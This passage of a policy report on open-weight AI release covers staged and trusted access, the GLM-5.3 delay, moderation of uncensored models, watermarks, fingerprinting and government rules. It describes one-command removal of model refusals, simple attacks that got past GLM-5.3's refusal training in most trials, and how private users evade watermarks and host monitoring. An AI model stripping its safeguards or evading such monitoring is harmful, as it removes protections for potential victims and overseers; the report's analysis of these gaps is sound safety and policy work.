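If a million people then download the model, a misuse rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 people misusing it. The true rate could be higher, because early users are usually people the developer had reason to trust.

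The copy from Brown also showed that one developer can delay a release only for as long as every other capable group is willing to wait. OpenAI's last release came nine months after its first, but the full-sized Brown copy was out after six. Its makers put the cost at about $50,000, which many universities or companies could afford. Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination within the AI community, and there was some. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had announced that he would publish his own copy in the summer of 2019, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

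### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

A developer can also keep the weights private and give access to the model's abilities in stages, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The company announced the model in April 2026, withheld it from commercial release, and gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

Anthropic chose the members itself, mainly because of the software they build or maintain. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations responsible for important software also got access. This is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, since when Apple fixes a flaw, the fix reaches a great many phones. But an organisation that Anthropic did not choose had no outside body to appeal to.

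The partners found more than 10,000 flaws, as Fasano and colleagues report, but each one stays dangerous until somebody repairs it. Suppose the people who maintain the affected software can repair 400 flaws a month. After a head start of five months, the share they have repaired is

(5 × 400) / 10,000 = 20 per cent

The other 8,000 flaws are still unfixed when attackers get a similar model. Finding flaws faster would not help in this example, because the maintainers, some of them busy volunteers, already have more reports than they can handle.

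The arrangement gives Anthropic a good view of what its partners do and lets it cut off any of them. However, the logs of partners' requests and the model's answers describe unpatched flaws in widely used software, so anyone who stole the logs would have a list of targets.

In June 2026, Anthropic turned this temporary arrangement into a product line by splitting one model into the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. A novelist or an accountant can use the model's general abilities without waiting for a decision about its hacking abilities, but honest security researchers who have only Fable are at a disadvantage. By November, when it announced the 5.2 versions, Anthropic was inviting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, so access was no longer limited to the original partners.

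OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Axios reported in June that the company had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive as well as more capable. Vetted defenders benefit mainly from the added permissiveness, since a model that refuses to write an exploit can't show whether a flaw is real.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai combined elements of open and closed release in August 2026. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai planned to test and strengthen its safety controls during that time, and that selected security partners would get access to the model in controlled environments.

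But the partners weren't the only people with access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a public API at launch. Z.ai could monitor these customers and ban them, so for two weeks it offered a closed model and delayed only unsupervised use.

Z.ai had already worked extensively with outsiders. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. These results came out with the announcement, so the work preceded the delay. It measured how useful the model was to defenders, not how well it resists attackers.

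There is much less evidence about what happened during the two weeks. IT之家 repeats Z.ai's description of a comprehensive safety evaluation. The model card that came with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives long lists of capability scores. It reports no safety evaluation results and names no safeguard that changed between the announcement and the release. Z.ai may have found and fixed serious problems, but the card doesn't show whether it did.

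The safeguards that Z.ai announced are easier to assess. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) mentions systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. When Fasano and colleagues tested it, simple techniques got past it in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attacks, and anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

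The length of the delay is slightly uncertain. The Hugging Face repository record, *GLM-5.3*, dates from 25 August and shows no gate on downloads. noze treats that as the release date, eleven days after the announcement, while IT之家 reports that Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August. By 2 September the model had 94,403 downloads.

Two weeks is a short time for repairs, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The period was also a poor test of misuse, because an attacker who knew the weights were coming and wanted to avoid being watched had good reason to wait. The US government's assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities came out on 17 September, too late to affect the release.

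A delay can still do some good if the developer makes it conditional. Z.ai could have let outside testers examine the model before it set a date, and said publicly which results would make it postpone the release. Instead, it announced the length of the delay before the evaluation had finished. The two-week delay may matter more for the precedent it set than for the extra time. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said it was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds.

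### Does vetting favour large organisations?

A vetting team has limited time, and checking a company with 200 million users may take no longer than checking a volunteer whose program has 2,000. A team that wants to protect as many people as possible will therefore start with the company. Large companies are also easier to check, because they have registered offices, security departments and lawyers who can sign a contract. A lone researcher who asks for working exploits from a new account looks like the criminals the team is trying to keep out.

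The number of direct users is a poor guide to importance, however. XZ Utils, a small compression tool included in most versions of Linux, depended for years on essentially one unpaid maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan made helpful contributions for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 secretly added a back door that could have given access to a vast number of servers. A Microsoft engineer noticed it by chance. The maintainer of a tool like this needs a language model that is strong at security work at least as much as a bank does, but Jia Tan, with that record, would have looked like a good candidate for access too.

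Vetting an organisation also provides little information about its staff. If one employee in 10,000 would misuse a powerful hacking model, a company that gives 50,000 employees access will include about five who would misuse it. Contracts and logs reduce this risk, but limiting access to a few large partners isn't automatically safe.

Judging by their partner lists, developers seem to favour well-connected organisations and those from their own country. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly large American companies, and the testers named for GLM-5.3 were all Chinese. Proving unfair selection would require figures on who applied and who was refused, and the developers haven't published these in any form that lets readers compare small and large applicants.

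Developers have found some ways to reach smaller defenders. In April 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The Linux Foundation can pass on help to projects that Anthropic would never vet individually. Axios describes a programme in which Z.ai offers to scan open-source maintainers' public code with a GLM model. A scan needs hardly any vetting, because the maintainer gets a list of flaws in code that is already public. But the maintainer can't direct the search and still has to write the fixes.

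### Publishing a smaller model

Some developers keep their strongest model closed and publish the weights of a weaker one, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma, and OpenAI does with gpt-oss. People can keep, change and privately run the weaker model. Its lower capability limits the harm it can do, and the developer may limit this further by filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data.

For a few days, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 while offering the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a plain MIT licence. Flash has 321 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash, nearly five times as many as the larger model had. Flash had been out for longer, but the difference also fits the earlier finding that most people want models they can afford to run. Even Flash needs 321 GB of memory at one byte per weight, which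 takes five H100 processors.

This option suits the clinic that sorts its letters and the student who wants a private tutor. It doesn't help someone who needs to run the strongest model privately, such as a security team that can't send its code to a foreign host. The developer also has to keep reassessing which models are weak enough to release. A size limit set in 2023 would be a poor guide now because smaller models have improved so much. A developer that trains its small model on its best model's answers also passes on some of the best model's abilities.

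### Can other options replace open weights?

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue that developers can largely achieve three aims of open release (outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI) in less risky ways. They suggest that developers give researchers, auditors and other developers the kind of access each needs, organise secure collaborations, and involve more people in decisions about how to build and govern AI. They recommend this for highly capable models that might cause extreme harm, and only at first, since such models may become safe to publish as society's defences improve. They also admit that the alternatives have shortcomings.

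Hosted access can be less useful than open weights and still be the better choice, as long as restricting the model prevents more harm than the benefit it loses. For example, if publishing a model's weights brings 100 units of benefit and 30 of harm, the net benefit is 70. If hosted access keeps 85 units of the benefit and allows 5 of harm, its net benefit is 80, so it is better than publishing. If it keeps only 70 units of the benefit and allows the same harm, its net benefit is 65, so it is worse. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the example shows why a safety argument should count the benefits that excluded users lose.

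The argument for intermediate access is strongest for outside evaluation. Testers at a government institute can learn a lot about a hosted model if the developer removes its filters for them, and a safe harbour would let many more people look for faults. The case is mixed for product development and research. Companies building products usually need good answers and a stable price, which an API can provide. But research on a model's internal workings has depended heavily on weights that anyone could download without giving a reason.

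Sharing control of a model more widely is the hardest aim to meet, because developers can consult the public about the model's behaviour but still decide whether to follow the advice. Consultation falls short of control most clearly in three things that people with their own copy of the weights have by default.

A host can offer privacy by promising not to read requests or by running the model on sealed hardware. Apple does the latter with Private Cloud Compute, which is designed so that even Apple's staff can't see what a user's device sends. A developer could run a misuse classifier inside the sealed system and let reviewers see only what it flags. That would protect most innocent conversations, but investigators could no longer search old logs for links between accounts, which is how they have caught some of the most careful groups misusing models. A hospital would also still have to send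 its records to an outside host.

Customers who want independence could negotiate a long notice period, or have a trustee hold a copy of the weights and release it if the developer cuts them off. Software companies make such escrow agreements for ordinary programs. A promise of notice would not help against a government order like the one of June 2026, and the same law would bind an American trustee. A trustee abroad would have to receive the weights in advance, which looks much more like an export than answering a prompt does.

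Hosted fine-tuning gives users enough freedom to modify a model for many ordinary needs, such as a house style or a technical vocabulary, but it doesn't allow changes that the host forbids. For example, the researchers who found the direction in a model's activations that controls refusals had to be able to delete it, which is also what an attacker wants to do.

Open weights are valuable to the hospital, the foreign agency and the researcher for the same reasons they are valuable to an attacker. Better engineering, such as sealed hardware, can give these users more of what open weights offer, but not all of it while the developer can still monitor and stop their use. Seger and colleagues are therefore right that other options can meet many of the aims of open release, though not for people who want independence from the developer.

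The case for trusted access also weakens with time. AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so a restricted model may soon have an open-weight equivalent. Once it does, restricting the original prevents little harm. Excluded users also lose less, because those with enough hardware or a willing host can use the open-weight model. Lawfare's commentator concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desk at home. Until then, trusted access is still the best way to give defenders a head start, provided they can use it to fix vulnerabilities.

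| Option | What users receive | What the developer can see | Can it withdraw access? | Whom it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Answers | Requests, answers and account details | Yes | People the host doesn't serve, and those who can't pay or share data |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from a customised model | The same, plus the training examples | Yes, including the customised version | The same people, and anyone who needs a change that the host forbids |
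| Research access | Internal measurements, or permission to test safeguards | Usually the experiments as well | Yes, within the limits of any contract | Researchers without an invitation or a recognised institution |
| Gated download | A copy of the weights | Who received the first copies | No | Rejected applicants, and people without the hardware |
| Use-restricting licence | The weights, with conditions | Only what users reveal | It can end the legal permission but can't remove copies | Honest users whose purpose the licence forbids |
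| Staged or delayed release | Smaller versions, or hosted access, before the full weights | Use of any hosted version, and partners' reports | Only until it publishes the weights | Everyone waiting for the next stage |
| Trusted access | Abilities that the public version withholds | Requests and answers, including unrepaired flaws | Yes | Small or unknown defenders, and those in the wrong country |
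| Small model open, strongest closed | A weaker model to keep, and hosted use of the best one | Use of the hosted model only | Only from the hosted model | People who need the strongest abilities in private |

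## Who can still act after the weights are public?

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it lost the power to monitor or ban people who run their own copies. But several others often handle a published model before anyone misuses it. Sharing sites store it, volunteers modify and compress it, companies host it, and programmers build it into apps. Each may notice some misuse, but a determined user can avoid any of them.

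| Who can act | What they can see | What they can do | How a determined user avoids them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing site, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | Files, descriptions and uploaders' accounts | Remove files and suspend accounts | Downloads early, or from another site |
| People who modify or compress models | Public requests for new versions | Decline to make them | Asks someone else, or does it alone |
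| Company that runs the model for customers | Requests, answers and payment details | Filter, log and ban | Changes host, or runs the model privately |
| Cloud company that rents out processors | The customer, the bill and network traffic | Close the account | Uses private or stolen machines |
| App maker | What users type, if the app runs on its servers | Filter and ban | Builds a private app from public code |
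| Social media company or DNA supplier | Posts or orders | Block them and report the customer | Finds a company that doesn't check |
| Victim | The damage | Report it and repair weaknesses | Hides behind false accounts |

### How copies multiply

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks "uncensored" language models, whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. It counts 3,471 published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 for each original.

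In late 2025 a free tool called Heretic let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. People had been publishing about 89 uncensored models a month, and over the next few months they published about 338. These figures are rough because 10a Labs sorted the models with a language model and did not check its accuracy by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already found 11,598 uncensored models on the site, so they are almost certainly common.

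Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so Hugging Face might easily shrink the supply by removing those accounts, but someone else could compress the same originals again. One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. 10a Labs believes that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't count them.

The use of uncensored models may depend more on how easy they are to run than on how many exist. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use them, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. Of the 1,643, 43 per cent mention Ollama, which offers ready-to-run models, while 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new projects began to climb as Ollama matured, months before Heretic increased the supply of models. If Ollama stopped listing uncensored models, some casual users would probably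 give up, though a programmer could still load the files by hand.

### What sharing sites remove

Hugging Face's rules have become stricter. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that the site dropped its distinction between "technical" and "human" content that year and began to consider a model's origin and how people had used it. Uploaders must now also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their files to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts. It also works with a company that scans models for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, but these scans protect people who download a model, not the people they might target with it.

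A hosting site can't easily tell from a model's weights what the model is for, so moderators depend on names, descriptions and complaints. Even obvious cases can get through. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports dozens of models whose file names advertised sexual images of female celebrities. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that store image models for an archive called CivArchive, and found that about 80 per cent had no description or an empty one.

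Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned paid requests for images of real people in August 2024. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) found in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that such requests continued. Over 14 months, they counted 24 requests for sexually explicit images of real people, ten of which lacked Civitai's notice that only non-sexual images of real people are allowed.

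In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models made to imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users copied them during that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to move them to Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the models stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

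CivArchive makes removing models even harder. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 models on it that offered content at least one major sharing site prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual images or copyrighted characters. Civitai had already removed 997 of them (12 per cent). The study did not count models that had disappeared from every site, so this figure is not the share of removed models that survive.

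Moderation stops some uploads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. It is unknown whether those models then appeared elsewhere. After Civitai tightened its general content rules in April 2025, the number of new models of the kinds Wang and colleagues tracked fell only from 451 that month to 446 in May.

Evidence about the images themselves is also discouraging. When a major deepfake site, MrDeepfakes, closed in May 2025, activity shifted to other sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that each of three other sites had more activity in one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. The closure may still have helped, since the tools were improving and activity might have grown even more without it.

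Sites could do better by sharing hashes, as Wang and colleagues propose. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It lets a site recognise an exact copy of a model that another site has banned, but changing a single weight changes the hash.

### Checks by companies that host open models

An inference company runs a model and charges customers for its answers. It can see their requests and the model's answers, as Anthropic can for Claude, so it could use similar classifiers, logs and bans. A cloud company that rents out processors knows who pays and how much computing they use, but normally not what they ask the model.

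Because GLM-5.3 needs expensive hardware, much of its use probably passes through hosts, though nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share. Download counts can't provide one, and Lambert and Brand supplement them with a separate measure of which models people use. Many uncensored models don't need a host. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of uncensored models had between three and eight billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

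There is little public evidence on how carefully hosts check for misuse, and most of it concerns images. In a letter to Hugging Face, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited a review of nearly 500 Spaces, apps that run on Hugging Face's site. Only 3 per cent showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the prompts or images that users submitted. Wang and colleagues found that one inference company, Runware, offered 3,928 of the models they had tracked. Runware doesn't publish how much customers use them.

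Some hosts advertise that their models don't refuse requests. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it alongside mainstream models such as Claude. A crime novelist may have good reasons to pay for this, but 10a Labs found at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, among the projects that use Venice's API or its commissioned model. Large cloud companies don't typically operate like Venice and the image apps.

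Competition between hosts weakens bans. Someone banned by Anthropic loses access to Claude until they find a way back in, but someone banned by one host of GLM-5.3 can open an account with another and keep using the same model.

### Tracing where a model came from

Provenance methods try to identify which model a copy came from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a modified model's weights remain closer to its parent's than to those of a separately trained model. A developer can also add a fingerprint by training the model to give odd replies to secret phrases.

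Suppose there are ten secret phrases, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the right reply to each. The chance that it gets exactly five right is

252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 1 in 40 million

There are 252 ways to choose five phrases out of ten, so an investigator who gets five right replies can be almost sure that the model descends from the fingerprinted one.

This could help a site find unlabelled copies of a banned model, or help a developer enforce its licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that AI-specific licences, including those that prohibit uses such as surveillance, carry over only 4.2 per cent of the time when developers build a model into an application.

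Tracing how all public models are related is much harder than checking the origin of one suspect model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models on Hugging Face, and comparing every pair would take about two trillion comparisons. A site could compare uploads only with well-known base models, but Casper and colleagues warn that current methods struggle with models merged from several parents. Distilled models are also hard to trace because they may have an entirely different structure from the models they learned from.

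Even perfect tracing of a model's lineage wouldn't reveal private use. An investigator can prove that a copy descends from GLM-5.3, but not who ran it or what they asked. The test requires either the weights or a way to send the model prompts, and investigators have neither when a gang runs the model on a private server, unless the police seize the server.

### Why users can avoid watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text or images. In one common method for text, a secret key marks half of all possible next words as "green" each time the model chooses a word. The software then raises the scores of the green words slightly. Ordinary text of 200 words contains about 100 green ones, so if a detector finds 140, the result is

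(140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

standard deviations above average, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

A company that hosts the model can apply this watermark to every answer. Someone who runs the model privately can use software that doesn't change the scores, and the text will again contain about 100 green words. A developer can try to train the pattern into the weights instead. But Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (deleting some weights) can make current watermarks undetectable, so a watermark may disappear even if nobody meant to remove it.

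Watermarks still help identify text from careless users and cooperative hosts. But text without a watermark may still have come from a model, including a closed one.

### Learning from incidents

A useful incident report identifies the model, the host and the method of misuse, but victims rarely know any of these. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from one board on the forum 4chan over 41 days, and more than half showed people who weren't celebrities. They used a commercial detector to help estimate which models had produced the files, and attributed two-thirds of the videos to the open-weight model Wan. These estimates help researchers see which models need better safeguards, but victims can't use them to find out who made a video.

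A public incident database built from news can record what journalists find but will miss most private misuse. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in one such database, draws on an article about tests by the group AI Forensics. Seven of the nine image-editing tools made fake nudes even though the testers did not try to get round their safeguards.

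Reporting works better where people already know whom to tell. Kamachee and colleagues cite the American hotline for child sexual exploitation, whose reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The total also includes cases such as grooming guides, so it doesn't show how many involved an open model.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, suggests that developers of open models learn about misuse indirectly, by studying abuse of similar hosted models and sharing early warnings. For example, Anthropic's account of how spies used Claude can help a developer guess how others might use GLM-5.3, but it doesn't identify anyone doing so.

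### Defences that don't depend on the model

Faster patching protects people no matter which model an attacker uses. Suppose attackers can exploit a flaw two days after a software maker publishes an update. If it takes 30 days for half of the remaining vulnerable machines to install the update, and another 30 for half of the rest, each machine is exposed for an average of

(30 / ln 2) × 2^(−2/30) ≈ 41 days

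If the halving time is three days, the average falls to

(3 / ln 2) × 2^(−2/3) ≈ 2.7 days

Patching cuts exposure by 93 per cent without anyone having to identify the attacker, but it does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological attacks by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking the customer's identity. These checks work even if the customer got the design from a textbook. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai lists mandatory checks among society's defences. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check, or alter the sequence. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

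Sexual images are harder to defend against. Victims can send hashes of known images to social media companies, which can block matching uploads. This limits an image's spread on participating sites, but it can't stop someone from making the image or sharing it in a private group.

### How much monitoring can others replace?

The answer depends mainly on how much misuse passes through hosts and how many of them check for it. Suppose 60 per cent of the misuse of an open model is hosted. If 80 per cent of that goes through companies that monitor as well as Anthropic does, they cover

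0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent

of all the misuse. If only 3 per cent does, the share of Spaces that showed signs of checking their output, they cover about 2 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and coverage would fall as attackers learned which hosts to avoid.

Imperfect barriers can still matter because many people don't want to do extra work. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models for generating adult images that were based on the first version of Stable Diffusion, but only 186 based on the second, whose developer had filtered adult images out of the training data. However, people who disliked the second version could keep using the first.

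These measures can therefore replace a fair amount of the monitoring of casual users and customers of careful hosts, but very little of the monitoring of a skilled group with its own hardware. In hacking and biology, better defences make up for some of the remaining lost monitoring, since they can stop an attack that nobody saw coming. They do much less to protect someone whose classmate makes a fake nude of them on a home computer.

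## What do governments require, and what do the two sides ask of them?

Once a model's weights are published, most of the companies that can still act check for misuse only by choice. Governments can require these checks, and they can also require developers to test a model before publishing its weights. As of December 2026, the European Union requires such tests for the largest models, open or closed. The United States relies on voluntary promises. China has binding rules for chatbots offered to its public, but mainly guidance on publishing weights.

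### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer normally has to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with details of the architecture and how to use the model, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

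The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences with special conditions for very large users, so Meta's Llama licence fails. GLM-5.3's licence probably fails too, because the largest companies need a security review from Z.ai before they can sell access to the model. GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence and could qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which the following formula estimates:

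operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Apertus, the Swiss model, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about as much text and comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold.

The amount of computation is a rough guide to danger. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion weights per token, so it could train on about 42 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, although later reinforcement learning also counts toward it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it isn't dangerous.

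### Complying with EU law after publication

Even if they publish the weights, developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate and attack their own models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can do most of this work only before release.

| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and attack the model | Test it with its safeguards trained away | Test modified versions that others publish |
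| Reduce risks | Filter the training data, or delay the release | Offer a corrected version and warn hosts |
| Report serious incidents | Set up a way for people to report them | Collect reports from hosts, users and journalists |
| Protect the weights | Guard them against theft | Nothing left to protect |

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show they comply. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, with allowance for how the developer plans to release the model. Current refusal training would not meet that standard in an open-weight model, so a developer would have to rely on filtered training data or show that the model is too weak to be dangerous even without refusals.

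The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, the order could only end official downloads.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that modifiers count as providers of a model only if they significantly change its generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest testing whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. AI Singapore's extra training of Gemma 2 falls far below that threshold, since it used a fortieth as many tokens as Google's original training. The threshold spares this useful public project a lot of paperwork, but it would normally also exempt someone who publishes an uncensored copy, because removing a model's refusals takes far less computation still.

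### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and act if they grew.

The Trump administration went further and promoted open models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the government's July 2025 plan, lists support for open-source AI alongside evaluations of foreign models. A few weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

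In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework left out open-weight models. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions as its sources for the exclusion. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a Daily Signal story, reports that officials were considering including open models later. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies.

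Open-weight models need to be tested before release because developers can't repair them afterwards, as they can with closed models. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only after anyone could download them.

The government has not published the framework. Nolan (2026) reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this, and that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that in October it was still unclear which models it covered.

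On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". An auditor could usefully check how a company decides whether to publish weights and what tests it runs first. But neither Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, nor any Chinese developer signed the accord.

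### Three bills in Congress

Congress has three proposals for binding rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table shows what each proposal would mean for open-weight models if it covered them.

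| Proposal | Who would test | Main power | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Publication stays possible unless the government steps in first |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve each advanced model before release | Developers can't publish until they have approval |
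| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Enforce safety standards and block release | Testing starts before the company uses the model itself |

All three depend on timing. A block could work completely if imposed the day before publication, but a day after, it would mostly affect people who obey the law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. Open-weight developers lag by about four months, so they could match today's best closed models well before most of the Act took effect.

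The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a closed model breaks into a company's network by itself, the developer can use its logs to examine what went wrong. With an open-weight model, a court would have to decide who was responsible: the original developer, the person who fine-tuned the model or the person who ran it. If developers were strictly liable for every modified copy, publishing even a harmless model could be too risky for a university.

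Pre-release approval may also conflict with the US Constitution, because American courts are suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down licensing rules for publishing encryption source code, which it considered speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. A court might treat weights differently, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, while hardly anyone reads weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should protect free speech anyway. A short deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a judge would help protect it.

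### China's guidance and plans

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and security. These rules apply to the service, so a company that hosts GLM-5.3 as a public chatbot in China has to comply. The rules don't set a general safety test for uploading weights to a site abroad.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has addressed open weights more directly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about its risks and their own responsibilities. This is advice, and warnings would do little to deter criminals.

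China's rules may become stricter. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards could therefore cover the decision to publish weights.

China could also restrict open weights for economic or strategic reasons. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the government was apparently considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, such limits would slow the spread of open weights more than any American rule would. The student in Havana would keep access to existing models but might never get newer ones.

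### What export controls can reach

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added an export licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the requirement didn't apply to open-weight models. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same weights online. According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, the practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain weights after publication, and the department isn't enforcing the requirement anyway.

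Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most likely chokepoints are hardware and its suppliers, because a government can stop a shipment of processors more easily than a file that thousands of people already have.

| What the government controls | What this could achieve | What it couldn't do |
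|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Slow the training of future models and make large ones harder to run | Remove models that already exist |
| Unpublished weights | Keep them from foreign buyers | Stop a foreign developer from training an equivalent |
| Published weights | Very little | Retrieve copies |
| Exports to a named company | Cut it off from American goods and technology | Stop people from downloading its models |

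In January 2025, the United States put Z.ai on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Z.ai went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans can download both. The listing may have made training slower or more expensive, but it didn't keep the models away from attackers. Uren still expected the Trump administration to list more Chinese companies to protect American investment in AI.

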